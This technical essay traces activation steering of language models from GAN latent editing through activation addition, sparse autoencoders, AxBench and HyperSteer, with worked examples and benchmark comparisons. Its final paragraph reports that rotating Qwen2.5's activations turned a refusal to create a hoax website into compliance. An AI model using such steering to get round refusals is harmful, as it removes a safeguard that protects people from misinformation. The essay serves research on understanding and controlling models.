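Suppose GPT-2 gives the next word "tasty" a probability of 0.09 and "studied" a probability of 0.01. If a classifier estimates the chance that the text is about science as 0.1 with "tasty" and 0.9 with "studied", multiplying each word's probability by the classifier's estimate gives 0.009 for both. The two words are now equally likely, although "tasty" was nine times as likely before.

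PPLM doesn't compute this product for every possible text, which would be impossible. It adjusts the model's activations by gradient steps instead. For every earlier token, the attention parts of a transformer store two vectors per layer, a key and a value, which later tokens use to retrieve information about it. (These differ from the keys and values of the rank-one update.) To write each new token, PPLM does the following:

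1. Run the model and compute how likely the attribute is.
2. Pass the gradient back to the stored keys and values, and change them to make the attribute more likely. Dathathri and colleagues repeat this three to ten times.
3. Run the model again with the changed vectors and draw the next token.

They leave the words already written as they are and change only these stored vectors, because the past text can affect future tokens only through these vectors.

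Unrecognisable pictures have a counterpart here, since following the classifier alone soon leads to unnatural text. PPLM therefore penalises changes in the model's predictions, and also mixes the changed distribution p̃ with the original p by drawing tokens in proportion to

p̃^γ p^(1−γ)

with γ between 0.8 and 0.95. For example, with γ = 0.9, a word with a probability of 0.5 in the changed model but 0.0001 in the original gets a weight of about 0.21. A word with a probability of 0.5 in both keeps its weight of 0.5.

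The image method edits h, the generator's input, whereas PPLM edits hidden activations, so the idea became a form of activation engineering only when it reached language models. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) call PPLM an early antecedent of such methods. This completes a documented chain from a partly adversarial image generator to steering vectors, but the last connection is weak because PPLM needs a classifier and new gradients for every token, while Turner and colleagues compute a vector once, without gradients.

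### Two researchers who worked on images and text

Alec Radford is the first author of both the DCGAN paper and *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), a study of text that many people now count among the precursors of steering. In the 2017 study, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. A recurrent network reads text in order and carries a fixed set of numbers forward, 4,096 of them in this case.

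Both papers are mainly about learning useful features from unlabelled data, and both test those features by fitting a linear classifier to them. Radford and colleagues trained DCGAN's discriminator on ImageNet, and its features gave 82.8% accuracy on CIFAR10, a separate set of small photographs. The review network reached 91.8% on a standard set of film review sentences, above the previous best of 90.2%.

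Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained the text classifier with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, and from its weights they found one unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units. They then fixed this "sentiment neuron" at 1 or −1 while the network wrote, and it produced positive or negative reviews accordingly. The evidence for this is a set of random samples. All the negative ones contained negative sentences, but some also contained praise, and one called the product a "great little item".

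This resembles the DCGAN experiment that removed windows from images of bedrooms. In both, researchers used a linear classifier to identify units in a network trained without labels, then overrode those units during generation. Radford worked on both experiments, so some influence is plausible, but he and his colleagues say they were inspired by research on text. Other groups had recently built text generators designed to separate content from properties such as sentiment or tense, and Radford and colleagues wondered whether their unit could do the same.

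Gabriel Goh also worked on both image and text models. In 2017 he decomposed their codes into meaningful directions. His method was related to the matrix methods behind PCA and used ideas from sparse coding, which describes each vector as a sum of a few elements from a long list. One of his text directions controlled whether a sentence was about one airplane or a group of them. He wondered why such structure exists, whether it comes from the data or the network's design, and whether every layer has it.

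Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to look for steering directions in language models, rest on the same assumption that an activation is a sum of a few elements. Goh and Radford both co-wrote a 2024 paper on scaling sparse autoencoders, which Ostermann and colleagues cite. Again, the overlap in people alone doesn't show that the later method came from the earlier one.

### From a maze to GPT-2-XL

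Alex Turner and his colleagues first added vectors to a network that played a simple game, in which a mouse moves through a maze toward a piece of cheese. A convolutional network with 3.7 million weights chooses each step. To make a "cheese vector", the team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They made a "top-right vector" the same way, using a maze with and without an extended path to the top-right corner.

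| Vector | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Little effect | The mouse ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | The mouse heads for the top-right corner | Little effect |

With a computer-generated maze, researchers can change one thing and leave everything else the same, as White did when he blurred his own training images. The vectors also worked in mazes other than the ones they came from, and the team could apply both at once. But each worked in only one direction, while White could both add and remove smiles. One possible reason is that the cheese signal is already at full strength when there is cheese in the maze, so adding more changes nothing.

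The team also found single channels, about halfway through the network, that tracked the cheese. When they set one of these channels to 5.5 at a chosen position, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. Bau and colleagues inserted doors into churches in a very similar way, and both edits were possible because convolutional networks have activation maps with positions. But the team found these channels by looking at the layer where the cheese vector worked best, and they don't mention *GAN Dissection* in their later review of earlier research, which suggests that the two experiments are not connected.

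In May 2023 the team reported that they could steer GPT-2-XL by adding the difference between its activations for two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They had called the approach "algebraic value editing", but Turner dropped that name because nobody knows what a model's values are. The new name, "activation engineering", was modelled on "prompt engineering". The team defined it broadly enough to include switching off attention heads, so the definition also covers what Radford and colleagues did in 2015 when they dropped feature maps from a DCGAN.

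#### What the team credited

Turner and his colleagues claimed to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations without using optimisation to find those vectors. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had optimised such vectors in 2022, and Turner and colleagues credit them for the term "steering vector". Subramani's group froze a small GPT-2 and used gradient descent to find a vector that made it produce a chosen sentence, such as "I love dogs". They could also change a sentence's sentiment by arithmetic on these vectors. In 2019 Subramani had shown that a trained language model could be steered to reproduce arbitrary sentences, a result that Dathathri and colleagues cite.

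The team said the most obvious related work was word2vec, the best-known method for making word vectors. They also discussed the attribute vectors of Larsen and colleagues, White's smile vector and Deep Feature Interpolation, and said there was "a ton of prior work" on generative models. Goh had asked why such directions exist, and the team was similarly puzzled by how well the method worked.

White's balanced smile vector led Turner to expect that a "be nice" vector would not change other behaviour, provided that niceness was the only consistent difference between the prompts and that the model represented it separately at the chosen layer. These conditions correspond to White's two problems, unbalanced examples and entanglement in the network, and balancing the examples can fix only the first.

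These credits show that the team knew the image research by the time they published, but not that it gave them the idea. The closest documented predecessor is their own maze experiment, and word2vec could have inspired steering vectors directly, as it did DCGAN's face arithmetic, rather than through the image research.

### Errors in later accounts

Interest in steering language models has grown quickly. Ostermann and colleagues counted papers with the word "steer" in their abstracts at the main computational linguistics conferences and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and found 3 in 2020 and 188 in 2025. The count includes some papers that use the word in another sense, and prompting was still far more common, with 1,795 papers in 2025. Most people who use steering vectors probably learn the GAN history from short related-work sections, some of which contain mistakes.

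Turner and colleagues describe the smile vector as "shifting activations along a direction that corresponds to smiles in images", citing Larsen and colleagues and White. Both of those papers edited the latent code, which is the generator's input. Editing a hidden layer is different because it can produce activations that no input would. The code of a photograph is an activation only in the broad sense that a VAE's encoder computes it. Upchurch and colleagues are a better precedent because they added a mean difference to hidden activations.

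The same related-work section lists PPLM among methods that change weights, although PPLM does not change GPT-2's weights. A table in the paper correctly places it among methods that change activations.

Ostermann and colleagues trace steering back to GANs and VAEs, which is broadly right, but two of their citations don't fit. For VAEs, they cite Radford's 2015 paper, which introduced DCGAN and contains no VAE. The paper by Larsen and colleagues would have been the right citation, since they computed attribute vectors with the VAE encoder in their hybrid model. For moving a latent point z along a direction to change a facial expression, Ostermann and colleagues cite *Network Dissection*, a 2017 paper by Bau and others, which measures how well individual units in image-recognition networks match visual concepts. Its successor, *GAN Dissection*, does edit a generator, but by changing units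 in hidden layers rather than by moving z. White's paper is the natural citation for the facial-expression example.

These mistakes don't affect Ostermann and colleagues' argument that steering should be classified as a way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning and prompting. But they could mislead someone who wants to know what the early experiments tested. The most common GAN edits moved z, so they provide evidence about the generator's input space. Evidence about hidden layers comes from less well-known experiments that changed activations directly.

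### Why attention moved away from GANs

GANs work best on narrow collections of pictures. StyleGAN produced its most convincing results when trained on a single subject, such as faces or churches. The variety of ImageNet was much harder for it, although a later version, StyleGAN-XL, extended it to such data. Diffusion models handled varied images better and became the basis of popular text-to-image systems. A written prompt can also do much of what people had used attribute directions for. Someone who wants a picture of a smiling woman with glasses can ask for one without collecting labelled faces or searching through principal components.

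No text GAN has come close to the quality of large transformer models. An image generator can learn from the discriminator's gradient because pixels can change by small amounts. Text consists of separate tokens, and one can't make "dog" slightly more like "cat" and still have ordinary text, so the gradient can't pass through the choice of a token in the usual way. Researchers found ways around this, and Dathathri and colleagues mention GANs as one existing way to control generated text, but note that each attribute needs its own training. Because the best language models weren't GANs, anyone who wanted to use GAN editing methods on them had to adapt the methods to a network with a different structure and kind of training.

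Interest in GANs has recovered somewhat since diffusion models displaced them. A GAN makes an image in one pass, while an ordinary diffusion model needs many. People can also edit a GAN's compact code with sliders, or vary it to get similar pictures. Diffusion researchers have come to value both properties, and some now use adversarial training, with a discriminator as in a GAN, to make diffusion models that need only one or a few steps. Researchers also continue to work on GANs themselves. In 2025, for example, De Mitri and colleagues studied how to train them with limited data.

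Researchers have also applied some of the older ideas to newer image models. In 2026, Meral and colleagues trained flow-matching models along arcs, ten years after White proposed arcs for moving between latent codes. There is still no text GAN that can compete with a transformer, however.

### Did safety researchers overlook earlier work?

In early 2023, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that interpretability researchers in his field were too isolated from related research and had sometimes given old ideas new names. One of his examples was the study of polysemanticity and superposition, which overlaps with older research on disentanglement. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

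GAN and language model researchers both studied why one part of a network affects several properties, but their explanations differ. The age direction in Progressive GAN added glasses largely because older people in the training photographs wore them more often. Superposition could occur even if the features were uncorrelated, because the network has more features to represent than dimensions. Researchers could take useful tests for side effects from the GAN literature, but not a solution to superposition.

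Turner's team is a partial counterexample to the charge, because they looked for earlier image research and credited it generously. But the related-work section of their 2023 paper cites only Larsen and colleagues and White on steering images. Their longer review adds several other papers but leaves out InterFaceGAN, GANSpace, SeFa and *GAN Dissection*. These later studies measured side effects, compared layers or tested whether units caused what appeared in the image, so they would have helped someone choose where to steer a model and how to check the result more than the first smile vectors would.

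Other safety researchers used GANs as evidence in a more theoretical debate. The alignment researcher John Wentworth cited *GAN Dissection* in connection with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different systems learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because these concepts summarise the information that matters at a distance. For example, a tree's position and size affect what you see from across the street, but the exact arrangement of its leaves hardly does. *GAN Dissection* found units for trees and doors in a generator that was never given such labels, which is some evidence for the hypothesis.

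StyleGAN's division between styles and random noise resembles the distinction between an abstraction and the details it leaves out, but it is a weaker example than it may seem because the designers built part of that division into the network. Each style acts on a whole channel at once, while the noise varies from pixel to pixel, so the noise is much better suited to fine detail from the start.

The evidence from *GAN Dissection* has a similar weakness, because the segmentation network could find only concepts that people had trained it to recognize. The people who described the living-room units agreed on fewer than half of them. The other units may represent concepts that people don't have words for, or they may not represent single concepts.

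## Steering a language model by the same steps

Like GAN researchers, someone who steers a language model with a vector has to choose where to intervene, find a direction, set the strength and check the output. The main differences arise because the output is text. The prompt has several token positions, so they also have to choose which ones receive the vector, and scoring a steered text automatically is harder than detecting added glasses in an image. The simplest method, activation addition, needs only two short prompts to find a direction.

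### One prompt pair, worked through

Suppose that GPT-2-XL should continue the prompt "I hate you because" in a friendly way. Turner's team used the words "Love" and "Hate" and made the edit just before layer 6 of the model's 48 layers, where each token position has a residual stream of 1,600 numbers:

1. Run the model on "Love" and record the residual stream at every position before layer 6.
2. Do the same with "Hate".
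3. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position, and multiply the result by 5.
4. Run the model on "I hate you because" as far as layer 6, add the result to the first positions, and let the remaining layers finish.

GPT-2-XL reads "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the team added a space after "Love" to make the lengths match. The model also puts a start marker before every text.

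| Position | Token in the prompt | Change before layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | none, because the two recordings are identical |
| 1 | I | 5 × ("Love" − "H") |
| 2 | hate | 5 × (space after "Love" − "ate" after "H") |
| 3 | you | none |
| 4 | because | none |

A transformer of this kind can't use later tokens, so the activations at "H" would be the same for any word that began with that token, and they contain no information about hatred. The model only has the whole word "Hate" at position 2, where the team subtracted the resulting activations from those of a space.

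The model predicts its next word from the position of "because", where nothing is added. From layer 6 onward, attention carries information from the two altered positions to later ones, including "because". It can also carry that information to each new word, so an edit to two positions can affect a whole paragraph.

Without the edit, the model called the other person a coward in one sample. With the edit, it continued "you're a wonderful person". Most of the team's published examples were the best of three attempts, and the best-known one, a declaration of love, was the best of thirty.

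Adding "Love" without subtracting anything didn't work well, even with a coefficient of 10. Subtracting the activations for a space helped, and subtracting "Hate" helped more. Subtraction probably helps because the activations for "Love" also contain whatever the model computes for any short text, and the subtraction cancels it. For the same reason, a GAN attribute vector is computed by subtracting the mean of the images without the attribute.

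### Layer, position and strength

To compare layers, Turner and colleagues made a vector from "weddings" minus a space and counted wedding-related words in the output. The vector worked best at layer 6, with a success rate of more than 90%, compared with about 2% without steering.

The team also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. At layers 10 to 17, the vector lowered perplexity for sentences about weddings and did not change it for sentences about shipping. Before layer 9, it made the model noticeably worse at predicting the shipping sentences. So the layer with the strongest effect had more side effects than layers 10 to 17, and counting only wedding words would have led to choosing it. Yang and colleagues had a different problem in StyleGAN, where editing the wrong layers changed a property other than the intended one.

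In *GAN Dissection*, people put door units where they wanted a door, but in a language model, a vector's position determines which tokens it can affect, namely the token at that position and those after it. The team generated 100 texts each with a wedding vector at the front, middle and end of a prompt. The texts averaged 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words, but the vector at the end broke the grammar. With the vector there, the model's most likely next words after "I went up to my friend and said" included "party", "ceremony" and "photographer". The model predicts the next word directly from the last position, so the later layers have little opportunity to fit the topic into a sentence.

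The strengths look enormous by GAN standards. The vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" is about as long as the activations it is added to, and the team multiplied it by 10. Transformers tolerate this better than a GAN's z would, because each attention and feed-forward part first rescales its input to a standard size. If the activation and the vector both have length 1 and are perpendicular, the sum has length

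√(1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05

After the edited activation is rescaled to length 1, it has a component of length 0.10 from the original activation and one of length 0.995 from the vector. The vector has almost replaced the original content at the edited positions, so it probably matters that the other positions keep their original content.

Rescaling doesn't make every large coefficient safe. The anger vector still gave readable text at 2,000, but a vector for talking about weddings gave gibberish at 100, and the team couldn't explain the difference. With the simpler "weddings" vector at layer 16, damage began above a coefficient of 3. Researchers therefore have to test each vector at a range of strengths, as they do with GAN directions.

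As a control, a random vector with the same length as the anger vector at a coefficient of 1 had no obvious effect on the text. But it changed the next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did on dozens of prompts. The anger vector's effect must therefore come from its direction, not the size of the disturbance.

The last step in the GAN procedure, making the edit permanent, is easy if every position receives the same vector. In GPT-2-XL, the feed-forward part of each layer ends by adding a fixed vector, its bias. Adding the steering vector to this bias shifts the residual stream entering the next layer by exactly that vector in every run. This doesn't work for the "Love" edit, which changes only two positions.

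### Other ways to find the vector

#### Averages over many pairs

When a steering vector comes from a single pair of prompts, its effect depends heavily on their wording. The vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" steered GPT-2-XL, but the vector for the same words in lower case had little effect, even though it was of similar length. Turner's team also spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model write French, but didn't find one.

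Contrastive activation addition, as Ostermann and colleagues describe it, averages the differences over many positive and negative examples. With n pairs of activations aᵢ and bᵢ, the vector is

(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = mean(a) − mean(b)

This is the GAN recipe for a smile vector, applied to hidden activations as in Deep Feature Interpolation. The right-hand side shows that pairing the examples doesn't change the calculation, but pairs make it easier to keep the two groups alike in everything except the concept.

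#### Classifiers that choose attention heads

A layer's attention part has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own output. Inference-time intervention trains linear classifiers on these outputs to find heads whose outputs differ between true and false statements, then adds vectors at those heads. According to Turner and colleagues, it adds them at every token position and needs dozens of examples, whereas activation addition needs only two.

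In the closest GAN precedent, Radford and colleagues used a linear classifier to choose which feature maps to drop when generating images of bedrooms. Both methods can select components that don't affect the output. For example, a head may contain information about the tone of a text without influencing the tone of what the model writes.

#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, splits each activation into a few parts chosen from a long list. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer vector z, in which most numbers are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

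x̂ = b + Σ z_f d_f

where each d_f is a learned direction, called a feature, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in z. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe how to steer with a feature. One fixes its activation z_f at a value α, runs the decoder, and adds back the part of x that the SAE had failed to rebuild. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

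x′ = x + (α − z_f) d_f

If α is 100 and the feature's activation at some token is 30, the edit adds 70d_f. Where the feature is inactive, the edit adds 100d_f. This is the same as insertion in *GAN Dissection*, except that it acts along a direction instead of on a unit.

SAEs resemble GANSpace and SeFa in that researchers first compute a list of directions and then name them. GANSpace and SeFa return at most one direction per dimension, all perpendicular to each other, while an SAE can return many more, which need not be perpendicular. Because there are so many, researchers usually have another language model write the names.

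#### Principal components and other searches

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied style channels, also tried PCA in *AxBench*, their comparison of steering methods. They ran it on the activations of texts that contain a concept and took the first component. PCA subtracts the mean, so it can find the concept only if the concept's strength varies from token to token. If every activation contained the same amount of the concept, subtracting the mean would remove it.

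A second method, linear artificial tomography, randomly pairs activations from texts with and without the concept, scales each difference to length 1, and runs PCA on the differences. This finds the concept if the concept is the largest difference between the texts. Otherwise, PCA can pick out text length or subject, much as SeFa ranked larger changes above eyeglasses.

One can also find a steering vector without example texts for the concept, by searching for a vector of fixed length that changes a later layer's activations as much as possible. This is SeFa's criterion applied to a stack of nonlinear layers, so it requires gradient descent instead of an eigenvector calculation.

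#### Vectors trained on the output

AxBench's own method, ReFT-r1, uses gradient descent to train one vector for each concept. It trains the vector both to make example responses containing the concept more probable and to detect the concept in text. Jahanian and colleagues trained their zoom and shift directions in a similar way.

| Language model method | Source of the vector | Closest GAN method |
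|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | One pair of prompts | DCGAN arithmetic with single faces |
| Contrastive activation addition | Mean difference over many pairs | Smile vector, Deep Feature Interpolation |
| Inference-time intervention | Classifiers choose the heads to edit | Dropping window maps in DCGAN |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features, named afterwards | GANSpace and SeFa, with insertion as the edit |
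| ReFT-r1 | Gradient descent on example responses | Trained zoom and shift directions |

### Prompt pairs that differ in more than the concept

White's smile vector also changed people's gender because more of the smiling faces belonged to women. Example texts can cause the same problem. If 80% of the cheerful texts contain exclamation marks, compared with 30% of the gloomy ones, a cheerfulness vector made from them will also make the model use more exclamation marks. As with the faces, the remedy is to balance the groups, so that the same share of texts in each contains exclamation marks.

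Balancing examples is often easier with text than with photographs, because anyone can rewrite a gloomy hotel review as a cheerful one with the same length and punctuation. In multiple-choice questions, you can put the cheerful answer under A half the time and under B the other half. Otherwise the vector will include the difference between the two letters.

Even "Love" and "Hate" differ in their first letter and number of tokens as well as in meaning. Averaging over synonyms would reduce the effect of the first letter, but not that of the number of tokens if most words for hatred had more tokens.

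The examples in AxBench have a larger mismatch. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the responses that contain the concept, while the model to be steered, one of Google's Gemma 2 models, wrote the responses without it. The mean difference therefore includes the full difference between the two models' writing styles. The positive and negative examples also use different mixtures of instructions. For a concept that belongs in ordinary prose, all the positive examples are prose, but about 30% of the negatives are code or mathematics. Having GPT-4o-mini answer the same instructions with and without the concept would have removed both differences, though it is unclear how much this would improve the mean-difference vectors.

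As with GANs, balancing doesn't help with a difference that nobody has noticed. Turner's team made a vector from the word "worst" minus a space and tested it on reviews of a restaurant in Las Vegas. At most layers it made negative reviews more probable, as intended, but also made neutral and positive reviews somewhat more probable. Perhaps "worst" also suggests that the text is a review. Subtracting "best" instead of a space might have cancelled that effect.

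### Activation addition's own tests

The paper first published as *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) exists in several versions with different conclusions. In the October 2024 version, Turner and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results in reducing toxic language and in turning negative film reviews positive. In the version for the 2025 ICLR conference, they wrote that the method "does not achieve SOTA".

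The claim was fragile because the sentiment test compared methods running on different models. In the test, a model read the start of a film review and had to continue it with the opposite sentiment, and a classifier judged whether it had. In the 2024 version, activation addition turned 66.9% of negative reviews positive with Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights. The best competing method, PREADD, reached 62.4% with an older model, OPT. Activation addition reached 56.4% on OPT.

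The sampling settings also differed. Turner and colleagues drew each word only from the most likely candidates that together made up 30% of the probability, while the published figures for the competing methods came from runs without this limit.

The ICLR version applies all the methods to a Llama 3 model, removes the limit, and uses a different classifier. The table gives the results for 1,000 reviews. Disfluency is the perplexity of the output under a language model, averaged here over the two directions.

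| Method | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.7% | 20.0% | 17.9 |
| Prompting | 26.5% | 24.6% | 18.2 |
| Activation addition | 39.5% | 34.9% | 29.2 |
| Language Model Arithmetic with a classifier | 47.1% | 45.9% | 17.3 |

Activation addition still beat prompting, but its texts were much less fluent. The winning method combines the predictions of several models, so it requires more preparation than choosing a pair of words for activation addition. Activation addition reduced the average toxicity score by 20% on one set of prompts, compared with 29% for the best method. On a second set, taken from an internet forum, it reduced the score by 6%, compared with 37% for the best method.

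Turner and colleagues attribute the new wording to stronger methods that had since appeared and to their own standardised tests. The tests seem at least as important, since PREADD was already in the 2024 comparison but now beat activation addition in one direction (42.0% against 39.5%) and nearly matched it in the other.

Their evidence on topics held up better. They generated 1,000 texts for each of several topics, and steering raised the share of texts about the topic by 5 to 25 percentage points. The wedding vector barely changed the model's answers to nearly 30,000 unrelated factual questions. That is a good test of side effects, but it covers only one mild vector at a coefficient of 1, and they didn't test reasoning.

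### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Turner's team compared the wedding vector early on with a prompt that just put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. On sentences about weddings, the vector lowered perplexity by 12.5% and the prompt by 11%. On unrelated sentences, the prompt raised perplexity by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged. This shows that the vector does something other than insert a word, but not that steering beats prompting, because nobody would write such a prompt in practice.

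AxBench is a much harder test. Wu, Arora and colleagues took 500 concepts for each layer they tested, using the names of SAE features as their source, and produced 144 training examples per concept. The steered model then had to answer ordinary instructions while working in the concept. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

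3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with a zero anywhere scores zero, so a fluent reply that ignores the concept scores zero, as does one that repeats "wedding" over and over. Wu, Arora and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of each concept's instructions and scored the answers to the other half.

The table gives the scores at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion weights, as reprinted in *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025). LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small addition to the weights, and LoReFT trains small changes to the activations.

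| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.714 | not reported |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting worked better on both models, and by a wide margin on the larger one. Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow written instructions. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to mention baseball, since they can use a prompt and it works better.

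The difference of means steered badly, yet it was among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained the concept. GAN researchers had found the same gap between recognising a concept and editing it. ReFT-r1 shows that a single vector per concept can steer much better than the difference of means if its training takes the model's output into account.

#### A partial defence of sparse autoencoders

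Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the SAEs had done badly because their features had poor labels. They relabelled the features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature predicts a tag if it is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens, and the match score is a version of F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts with both the tag and the feature, FP the number with only the feature, and FN the number with only the tag. F1 ranks features in the same order as the IoU used in *GAN Dissection*. The modified version also adjusts for how common each tag is. Jørgensen and Hansen then dropped features with too little influence on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate strength for each.

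With features chosen this way, the SAEs came close to the reference score for LoRA, but not to the one for prompting. The features' labels were therefore a large part of the problem. But the test was easier, because it used the 50 concepts that an SAE represents best instead of 500 sampled from a list. The procedure also needs thousands of labelled posts, and the main attraction of SAEs was that they needed none. As with unsupervised GAN directions, much of the work is finding out which candidates are useful.

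#### A network that writes the vectors

Every method described so far requires new examples or a new search for each concept. HyperSteer trains a second network that reads an instruction, such as one to use C++ syntax, and outputs a steering vector. This network is a copy of the steered model without some of its later layers. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 instructions, each with 72 user prompts, so that adding its vector at layer 20 made the desired responses more probable.

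They tested three versions, which differ in the information the network receives about the user's prompt. The test used 500 instructions from training, paired with new user prompts, and 500 instructions not used in training.

| Method | Known instructions, 2B | Known, 9B | New instructions, 2B | New, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.751 | 0.373 | 0.633 |
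| HyperSteer, also reads the user's prompt | 0.547 | 0.842 | 0.480 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, also reads the model's activations | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 |

The best version matched prompting on known instructions but did worse on new ones, where a user would need it most. Each doubling of the training data improved performance on new instructions by a roughly constant amount, and performance was still rising when the data ran out.

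On the smaller model, the version that sees only the instruction scored about the same as ReFT-r1 (0.512 and 0.509). Both use one fixed vector per concept. Letting the vector depend on what the model is processing raised the score to 0.742, so a fixed vector seems to be a serious limitation. Jahanian and colleagues' curved paths had a similar advantage for zooming GAN images.

This success makes steering look more like prompting. HyperSteer needs a second language model to read a written instruction, and a good part of its performance comes from that model's earlier training. In a small test with ten concepts, starting the second model from random weights lowered the score on known instructions from 0.733 to 0.601. HyperSteer also lacks the simplicity that made activation addition attractive.

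GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that HyperSteer learned to imitate and also scored HyperSteer's output. If it gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, methods trained on its responses have an advantage over prompting. InterFaceGAN's evaluation had a similar weakness, because one recogniser both labelled the faces and scored the edits. All the scores here also come from Gemma 2, a family of fairly small models from 2024. Larger models follow instructions better, which could widen prompting's lead.

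### Inputs on which a vector fails

Steering can work well on average and still do nothing, or have the opposite effect, on some prompts. Suppose a vector raises the chance of a cheerful answer by 30 percentage points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 10 points on the rest. The average rise is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 10 = 18 points, which could be mistaken for a moderate success on every prompt. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that steering vectors fail or reverse on some inputs, and BigGAN's colour directions also failed on some categories.

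AxBench can miss such cases because it scores each concept on only five instructions, after using five others to choose the steering strength. A vector that fails on 20% of prompts would still succeed on all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The average over 500 concepts can still be quite precise, but anyone who plans to use a particular vector should test it on at least a hundred varied prompts and report how often it helped, did nothing or backfired.

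## Why some GAN methods do not carry over to transformers

GAN editing relied on five properties of the generator and its training data. The input came from a known distribution, one code determined the whole image, the training pictures often had a single subject, the output could change gradually, and hidden units had positions in the picture. Transformer language models differ in all five. Some differences make an attribute direction harder to use, while others rule out a GAN method.

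### Activations have no standard length

A GAN's designers choose the distribution of the latent code z, so anyone can calculate how long a typical code is and how far an edit departs from it. The distribution of a transformer's activations instead results from training, and it differs between layers, token positions and models.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the norm of the residual stream tends to grow exponentially from layer to layer. The first token's norm is often an outlier. In GPT-2 models, it is typically close to ten times that of other tokens, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), and much of its growth happens in a single layer, where it rises from about 500 to 3,600.

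The same coefficient can therefore have a strong effect in one place and a negligible effect in another. Suppose a steering vector of length 10 is at right angles to the activation. Adding it to an activation of length 10 turns the activation by 45 degrees, but adding it to one of length 100 turns it by less than 6 degrees. The next layer normalises its input first, so it responds mainly to this change in direction. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that a number in the residual stream can even become very large with little effect on what the next layer computes.

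Within a single layer, activation lengths can be closer to those in a GAN. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that lengths at a given layer vary little from one input to another, and treats the activations as points on a sphere. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that lengths were roughly constant in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma.

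Random GAN codes are spread over a sphere, and two of them are almost at right angles. Transformer activations are less spread out, even where their lengths are similar, and the activations of two random tokens tend to point in similar directions. An edited activation can therefore have a normal length and still point in a direction that no text would produce.

### Rotating the activation

If direction matters more than length, one can turn the activation toward the concept instead of adding a vector. Let x be an activation of length r, and s a steering direction of length 1. Let v be the direction of the part of x that is perpendicular to s, also with length 1. The rotated activation is

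y = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

where γ is the cosine of the angle between y and s. With r = 50 and γ = 0.6, y is 30s + 40v, and its length is √(900 + 1600) = 50, as before.

This moves the activation along the same arc that spherical interpolation would follow from x toward s. White used arcs because a GAN has hardly any training on codes of unusual length. Arcs are less necessary in a transformer, which normalises lengths anyway. This arc also ends at the concept alone, rather than at the code of another complete image as White's did. With γ = 1, every token's activation would point in the same direction, and the edited layer would pass on nothing else about the text.

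In *Spherical Steering*, You, Deng and Chen (2026) proposed rotation because adding a vector changes an activation's length, which they feared could harm the text. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), their method rotates an activation only if it points far enough toward the opposite of the concept. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) instead rotates activations within a fixed plane, to any chosen angle. Adding a vector can only turn an activation by less than 180 degrees, and ablating a direction always leaves the activation at 90 degrees to it. In one published example, Qwen2.5 refused to create a hoax website at 20 degrees, offered only a description of one at 100, agreed to write it at 200, and suggested a page about recognising misinformation at 300.

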